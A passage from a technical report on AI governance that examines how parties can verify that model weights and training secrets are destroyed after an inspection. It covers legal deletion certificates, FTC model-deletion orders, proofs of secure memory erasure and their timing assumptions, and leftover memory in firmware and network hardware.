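Encryption may also fail with time. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf note that an adversary can store encrypted data until someone finds a way to break the cipher. This risk is tolerable for weights, since a model that leads the field today will probably have little commercial value in ten years. Medical records or classified intelligence in the training data may need to stay secret for longer, so it is safer to melt the drives as well as destroy the key.

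### What courts and regulators accept

Courts routinely face the same problem, and mostly accept a signed statement that the copies are gone. In civil lawsuits, companies hand confidential documents to their opponents under a protective order, which restricts how the other side may use them. The model order of the federal court in Northern California gives the recipient 60 days after the case ends to return or destroy the material. The recipient must then certify in writing which categories of material it returned or destroyed, and that it has kept no copies. The model order does not provide for anyone to search the recipient's computers. It also lets lawyers keep an archive of court papers, correspondence and their own work, even if these contain confidential material.

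The same court has a stricter model order for source code. The opponent's experts read the code in a secured room, on a computer without internet access, and may take away only limited paper printouts. This prevents most copies from being made, which is more reliable than asking for them to be deleted.

A recent settlement over AI training data also relies on a certificate. Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires the company to pay at least $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files, and all copies that originate from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. The company must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. Any legal duty to preserve evidence takes priority over the destruction.

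The agreement's destruction clause does not name an outside checker, a method of erasure or a list of devices. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge counted the destruction as a benefit to the authors and kept the power to enforce the settlement. The judge entered final judgment on July 20, 2026, so the 30-day deadline for destruction was August 19, unless a preservation duty delayed it. If files survived, the authors could go back to the court, but they would first need a reason to suspect it.

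The clause also lets Anthropic keep the copies it made by scanning books, even of the same titles. An examiner who searched the company's storage for a sentence from one of the books might therefore find it in a legal file. Similarly, in replay, examining a leaked model would not reveal which of several identical copies it came from. A hidden mark in the inspection copy could identify the source, but adding it would change the file, so the file would no longer match its commitment.

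The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any models, and in it the company states that no part of the two collections was in the training data of its commercial language models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models in several cases. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, gave the company 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed with its users' biometric information. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data that its app had illegally collected from children. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its facial recognition system and the models based on them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same.

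Here too, the evidence comes from the company. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand records and interview employees, but its order does not require an independent expert to examine the company's machines.

A certificate of deletion helps by making a named person liable if the claim is false. The document alone doesn't make deletion more likely, because a dishonest company can sign the same one as an honest company. Liability works reasonably well when a company has hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a hidden copy, and is in a country whose courts can punish it.

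A certificate backed by penalties works less well for stolen weights. Suppose a secret copy of a leading model is worth $1 billion to the inspector's side and has a 5 percent chance of being discovered. The penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter that side from keeping it. No court could impose that on a rival state, and a state's own employees may regard keeping the copy as their duty. A certificate is still worth having in a treaty, because it records who claimed what, and the other side can cite it if contrary evidence emerges later. It should be attached to the custody record, which has to cover every device from the beginning. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if tracking breaks down before a device reaches the place where it is erased, the certificates show only that some devices were wiped, not that all of them were.

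### What people remember

People who attend an inspection can remember what they learned after the machines are erased. Nobody can memorize a trillion weights, but some of a developer's most valuable secrets are short. An engineer who sees the training data mixture, the learning rate schedule or an unusual feature of the model's design could write it down from memory later. Protective orders partly allow for this by limiting what people may do with their knowledge and letting lawyers keep their own notes.

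Inspectors still know what they saw, even if they are restricted in where they may work afterwards. The best protection is to show them less, for example by using a replay that releases only a verdict.

Encryption keys need particular care because people can memorize them. Cryptocurrency owners routinely write down a 256-bit key as 24 ordinary words, which a determined person can learn in an afternoon. Someone who remembered such a key and had access to a stolen encrypted copy of the weights could decrypt the whole model, even after both sides had destroyed every official copy of the key. The replay machine should therefore generate and combine keys without ever displaying them.

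## Proofs that a machine's memory has been overwritten

A replay cluster's chips won't be destroyed after each inspection, so the developer needs other evidence that the weights are gone. One way to get it is a proof of secure erasure, in which the developer has the machine fill its memory with data the developer chose, then checks that the data are there. If the data take up all the memory, the weights can't still be in it.

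The method comes from research on securing small devices. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik wanted to clear malware from cheap sensors before installing new software, without opening each one. They could not rely on a sensor's own report that it had erased everything, because malware might have produced the report. Similarly, a developer cannot rely on a report from the replay machine's holder (the inspector or the joint facility) that the machine's memory is empty.

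### Filling the memory and asking for pieces

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes Perito and Tsudik's protocol. The checking computer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory. The device then computes a short checksum of all the data, using the last bits to arrive as a key. It can't start the calculation without the key, so it has to store everything that came before. The data must be random because a device sent only zeros could record that in a few bytes and use the rest of its memory for something else.

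Several later protocols replace the checksum with timed queries. Once the memory is full, the checking computer picks locations at random, and the device must return the contents of each one before a deadline. The deadline leaves enough time to read the contents from memory but not to recompute them or fetch them from another machine.

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols over Bluetooth on three small microcontrollers, erasing between 2 and 8 KB. No protocol was best on all three. On one device, sending 8 KB of random data took 23 seconds, while a protocol that generates the data on the device took 1.9 seconds. On the other two, which used a simpler Bluetooth module, sending the data was among the fastest methods, so the choice depends on the connection as well as the processor. The replay cluster described earlier has about 142 TB of working memory across its servers and AI chips,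 more than ten billion times as much as any of these tests erased.

Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish this kind of erasure from data destruction. Their protocols replace what a device can read from its own memory, but are not designed to stop a laboratory from recovering traces of the old data by taking the hardware apart.

### What the proof takes for granted

The developer has to know how much memory the machine has, because the challenges can show that a given amount is full but can't rule out additional memory. If a machine has 120 GB and the developer fills only 100 GB, the holder can keep stolen data in the other 20 GB and still answer every challenge correctly. Both sides therefore have to inspect the machine and count its parts before the replay, which is difficult if the other side is a state that can make its own chips.

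The machine must also have no fast outside helper, since another computer could store the developer's random data and supply the answers. Perito and Tsudik proposed jamming the radio signals of all nearby devices. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) proved that, under standard assumptions, no protocol is secure if the helper can be right beside the checking computer, but that one can be secure if the helper must stay some distance away. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presented protocols that tolerate a distant helper with unlimited computing power. The helper may communicate with the machine between questions, as long as it is too far away to answer one before the deadline.

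The deadline for a reply determines how distant a helper machine must be for the test to rule it out. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal could reach a helper 100 km away and return within a 1-millisecond deadline. A helper in the next rack adds a delay of only about a tenth of a microsecond, roughly the time a computer needs to read its own memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a timing device on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's. Existing methods can make easier distinctions, such as telling memory from flash storage, and most need a timing device close to the machine.

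*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a test that depends on bandwidth instead. The chip has to hash a large amount of data, which takes noticeably longer if the data are not in its own memory. This gives statistical evidence but not proof. In a joint facility, it is simpler to unplug every cable except the one that carries the challenges and have the guards confirm that there is no other connection.

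The third assumption is that the memory and disks of all the machines are full at the same time. If the developer wiped the cluster's 54 servers one after another, the holder could keep moving the weights to a server whose turn had not come or had already passed. The holder could also move them between the memory and the disk of a single machine. All the memory and disks must therefore be full before the developer asks the first question, and the developer must draw the questions at random from all of them.

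### Labels that take too long to recompute

Instead of sending terabytes of random data, the developer can send a short random seed and have the machine generate the data itself. But the machine could then regenerate the data when needed instead of storing it. For example, if each block of data is the hash of the block before it, a cheating holder could store only every tenth block, use the other 90 percent of the space for stolen weights, and recompute any missing block with at most nine hashes.

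Bursuc and colleagues prevent this with a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Each point has a label, which the machine computes from the labels of its parents, the points with arrows leading to it:

L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ))

Here n is the point's number, p₁ to pₖ are its parents, and H is a hash function that the seed determines. The machine fills its memory with the labels of certain points and discards the other labels along the way.

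The researchers build the graph recursively, joining two smaller copies of it through a dense web of paths at each size. Storing some of the labels blocks the paths through those points, but many long paths remain. If the machine should store m labels and the holder keeps only m − 100, at least 100 of the required labels take a long chain of hashes to recompute. Each hash in the chain depends on the one before it, so extra processors don't speed up the work.

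Let γ (gamma) be the minimum length of that chain, and q the number of hashes that a cheating holder can compute one after another before the deadline. The method works if

q < γ

The holder then can't recompute a discarded label in time. If the holder keeps a share s of the required labels, the probability of answering r random questions correctly is about sʳ. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, malware that takes up 6 KB of a device's 100 KB of memory has a 0.1 percent chance of escaping detection after 112 questions.

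The erasing program has to stay in memory, so it can't erase itself. Bursuc and colleagues therefore designed the graph so that the machine can overwrite discarded labels as it goes and needs almost no extra workspace. Their prototype took up 3.4 KB. An older graph-based protocol could provably erase only 1/32 of a device's memory.

Their tightest guarantee applies to holders who never guess. These holders compute only genuine labels and give only answers they know to be correct, though they may compress or mix the labels in any way. The guarantee for holders who do guess is much weaker. With 32-byte labels, 130 GiB of memory (about 140 GB) and 40,900 hashes before the deadline, it does not rule out that a holder has kept up to about 18 percent of the memory for other data. No attack that exploits this gap in the proof is known, and the researchers call for more work to close it.

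### Amodo Design's experiments

In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering firm Amodo Design tries the graph method with AI hardware in mind, starting with a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. The engineers built the erasing program into a stripped-down operating system, which the computer loaded over the network. The program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The hardest part was deciding which memory to spare, because overwriting the wrong memory crashed the machine.

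They then measured how fast a server processor and an NVIDIA H200, an AI chip, could compute hashes. Most of the figures for large machines are calculations from such measurements:

| Result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hash rate of the server processor | 40.9 million per second | Measured |
| Writing 1 TB to a solid-state drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Filling 130 GiB with one large graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the hash rate |
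| Filling a GB200 tray, without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on a smaller machine |
| Filling a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the single drive |
| Memory left unwiped | Less than 1 GiB | Expected, not yet shown |

A GB200 tray is a drawer of processors and AI chips that slides into one of NVIDIA's large racks.

The 61 hours come from labels that the machine computes and then discards. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes, but with one large graph the machine has to compute 9.1 trillion, or nearly 2,100 for each one it keeps. At 40.9 million hashes a second, that takes 61 hours. (Amodo Design's original post gave different results because it left out part of the rule that only labels that are hard to recompute count.)

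The graph can be much smaller, because γ only has to exceed q. Amodo Design assumed that an answer takes at most 1 millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes. The construction requires γ to be a power of two, so the smallest value that works is 65,536. A graph with that γ fills 2 MiB, and the machine can build a separate one for each 2 MiB of its memory. According to a formula from Bursuc and colleagues, this reduces the work to 550 hashes per stored label. At the measured rate, 130 GiB would then take about 16 hours, or half an hour if 32 processor threads each worked at that rate on different graphs.

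The safety margin is thin. If a cheating holder had a processor that computed hashes 1.7 times as fast as the one Amodo Design measured, q would exceed γ and the holder could recompute missing labels in time. A state might well build such a processor. Raising γ widens the margin, and the hashing work grows much more slowly than γ. By the same formula, doubling γ adds 12 percent to the hashing and multiplying it by 16 adds 54 percent, so rival states should choose the larger value.

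Amodo Design also uses a different hash function for each kind of memory. The one for the server's ordinary memory runs fastest on the main processor, and the one for the AI chip's memory suits the AI chip, so neither processor can easily recompute labels that the other has discarded. The firm has not yet reported how long the challenges take. Cankaya mentions another project, not yet published, that fills all the memory with data sent from outside.

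### What random questions miss

The sampling formula that applies to commitments applies here too. If a cheating holder keeps 1 percent of the memory for stolen data, each random question has a 1 percent chance of asking for a missing label, and 500 questions reveal the cheating with a probability of about 99 percent. Smaller thefts need many more questions. The following figures are for 130 GiB of memory and assume that the holder gains nothing by guessing:

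| What the holder keeps | Questions for a 95% chance of detection | Time at 1 millisecond each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the memory (1.3 GiB) | 300 | 0.3 seconds |
| 100 MB | 4,200 | 4 seconds |
| 1 MB | 420,000 | 7 minutes |
| A 32-byte key | 4.1 billion, without repeats | 48 days |

Seven minutes of questions would be acceptable, but the developer also has to know the right answers. To check one label, it must compute the 2 MiB graph that contains it, which takes 36 million hashes, or almost a second on one processor thread. Checking 500 answers therefore takes about seven minutes of computing. Asking 420,000 questions would involve nearly all of the 66,560 graphs, so the developer would have to do about as much hashing as the machine did. It could do this before or while the machine fills its memory.

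The developer can't ask about the space that the erasing program occupies, so no number of questions would find a 32-byte key hidden there. That space could also hold the settings of a training run, a short piece of code or a few pages of training data.

Proofs of erasure protect a model's weights far better than they protect the developer's short secrets. The finished trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB, or 1.4 percent of the cluster's 142 TB, so the developer would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding it with 500 questions. Spreading the model over all 54 servers would not help the holder, because the developer draws the questions from the whole cluster. Even if the holder compressed the weights to a quarter of that size, about 850 questions would give the developer a 95 percent chance of finding them.

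### Sending the data from outside

The graph method saves bandwidth, which matters most for small wireless devices. In a replay room, the developer could instead send random data over a fast cable, as in Perito and Tsudik's original design. Amodo Design decided against this because filling a whole rack's 500 TB over an ordinary 400-gigabit-per-second link would take two to three hours. But filling the replay cluster's 142 TB over the same link would take only 47 minutes.

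Generating the data on the machines could take longer. With the small graphs, a server with 2 TB of ordinary memory would need about seven hours if 32 threads each ran at the measured rate. Using more threads or removing memory modules that the replay does not need would shorten this.

Sending the data also makes cheating harder. The developer can generate the data from a secret key while sending them, so it doesn't have to store a copy of all 142 TB. The machine never receives the key, so it can't recompute data it has discarded, however fast its processor is. The condition q < γ then no longer matters, and the deadline only has to rule out help from elsewhere.

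The mathematical guarantee is stronger as well. Bursuc and colleagues prove that even a holder who guesses can gain only about one bit for every 256-bit block. For a 2 TB model hidden in 142 TB, this still gives 500 questions at least a 99 percent chance of success. (The proof is for truly random data. Data generated from a key are only as good as the cipher.)

The machine's answers could reveal the inspector's secrets to the developer, such as tests the inspector wants to keep from potential cheaters. This risk is small because the developer knows every correct answer in advance, so the answers can carry hidden information only through their timing or through deliberate errors, which would make the machine fail the test.

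### Replay machines without disks

Disks are by far the slowest part of a wipe. The drive that Amodo Design tested was advertised at 4,000 MB per second, but it reached that speed only for the first 12 GiB or so, which went into a fast cache. After that, the speed fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Wiping 15 TB of disk might take 24 hours, and leaving the replay cluster's 430 chips idle for that long would cost about $20,600, slightly more than the replay itself. Amodo Design wants to try writing to several drives in parallel, which could shorten the wipe considerably.

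Even with faster writing, the proof would not cover a drive's hidden spare space. At the ratio in NIST's example, 15 TB of visible disk space comes with about 2 TB of hidden space. A holder who controlled the drives' internal software could fit the whole finished model in that hidden space.

The sensible solution is to leave disks out of the replay machines, as Shavit proposed for the trusted cluster. Amodo Design has demonstrated this on a small scale with a Raspberry Pi that loads its operating system over a network. The replay machines could load theirs from a single computer that both sides have inspected. The developer's files can come in over a cable, or on portable drives that are melted afterwards while both sides watch. Without disks, a crash can mean repeating a day's work, but that takes about as long as wiping the disks once, and crashes should be less frequent than inspections.

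The machines can also be switched off for an hour after the overwriting, since each method covers a weakness of the other. An hour without power clears ordinary working memory, including the part that held the erasing program and the small caches inside the chips, which the questions can't easily check. But a dishonest holder could replace a memory module with one that keeps its data without power. Overwriting would fill that module with the developer's data, as long as its true size matched the declared one. For the whole cluster, both steps would take less than two hours and cost about $1,500 in lost computing time. Before the overwriting starts, the inspector has to take out the few kilobytes it needs in case of a dispute, and both sides should check what these contain.

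Neither step recovers copies that left before the wipe, so the guards must stay at the door throughout.

### Memory in firmware, network cards and switches

A server's startup software (the firmware) and anything hidden beside it survive both overwriting the main memory and cutting the power. Amodo Design expects that some memory still can't be wiped because it holds drivers and keys, and it lists network switches as an open problem.

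If each of the cluster's 54 servers had 1 GiB left unwiped, the total would be about 58 GB. That could hold only 3 percent of the finished model, but it is far more than enough for the developer's code and training settings. The wipe would still cover 99.96 percent of the memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which considers wipes as a way to hinder undeclared training, calls for more than 99.99 percent and doubts that this is achievable, partly because of memory hidden in firmware.

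Some network cards are small computers with their own processor, memory and storage. If every server had a card with 32 GB, the cards could together hold 1.7 TB, or most of the finished model. Switches need memory only to hold traffic for a moment, but many contain a small management computer with a disk. The parties should therefore choose the simplest cards and switches that work, remove any unneeded storage, and include the remaining memory in the overwriting where possible.

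The parties can check firmware chips by comparing their contents before and after the replay, because filling them with random data would make the server unusable. Both sides first read each chip with an external device, record a hash of its contents, and disable writing if the chip allows it. After the replay, they read and hash the chip again. If the hash has changed, someone has written to the chip, and the parties can replace it cheaply. This check covers only the storage that the chip makes available to the external device, so a specially built chip could still hide a few megabytes.

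Because short secrets could survive all these steps, the machines should never leave the room intact. A training recipe hidden in a network card is useless to the inspector's side until someone carries the card out or connects it to the outside world. The same cluster can stay under guard and be used for repeated inspections for years. When its chips are too old to be worth much, it can be destroyed in a furnace while both sides watch.
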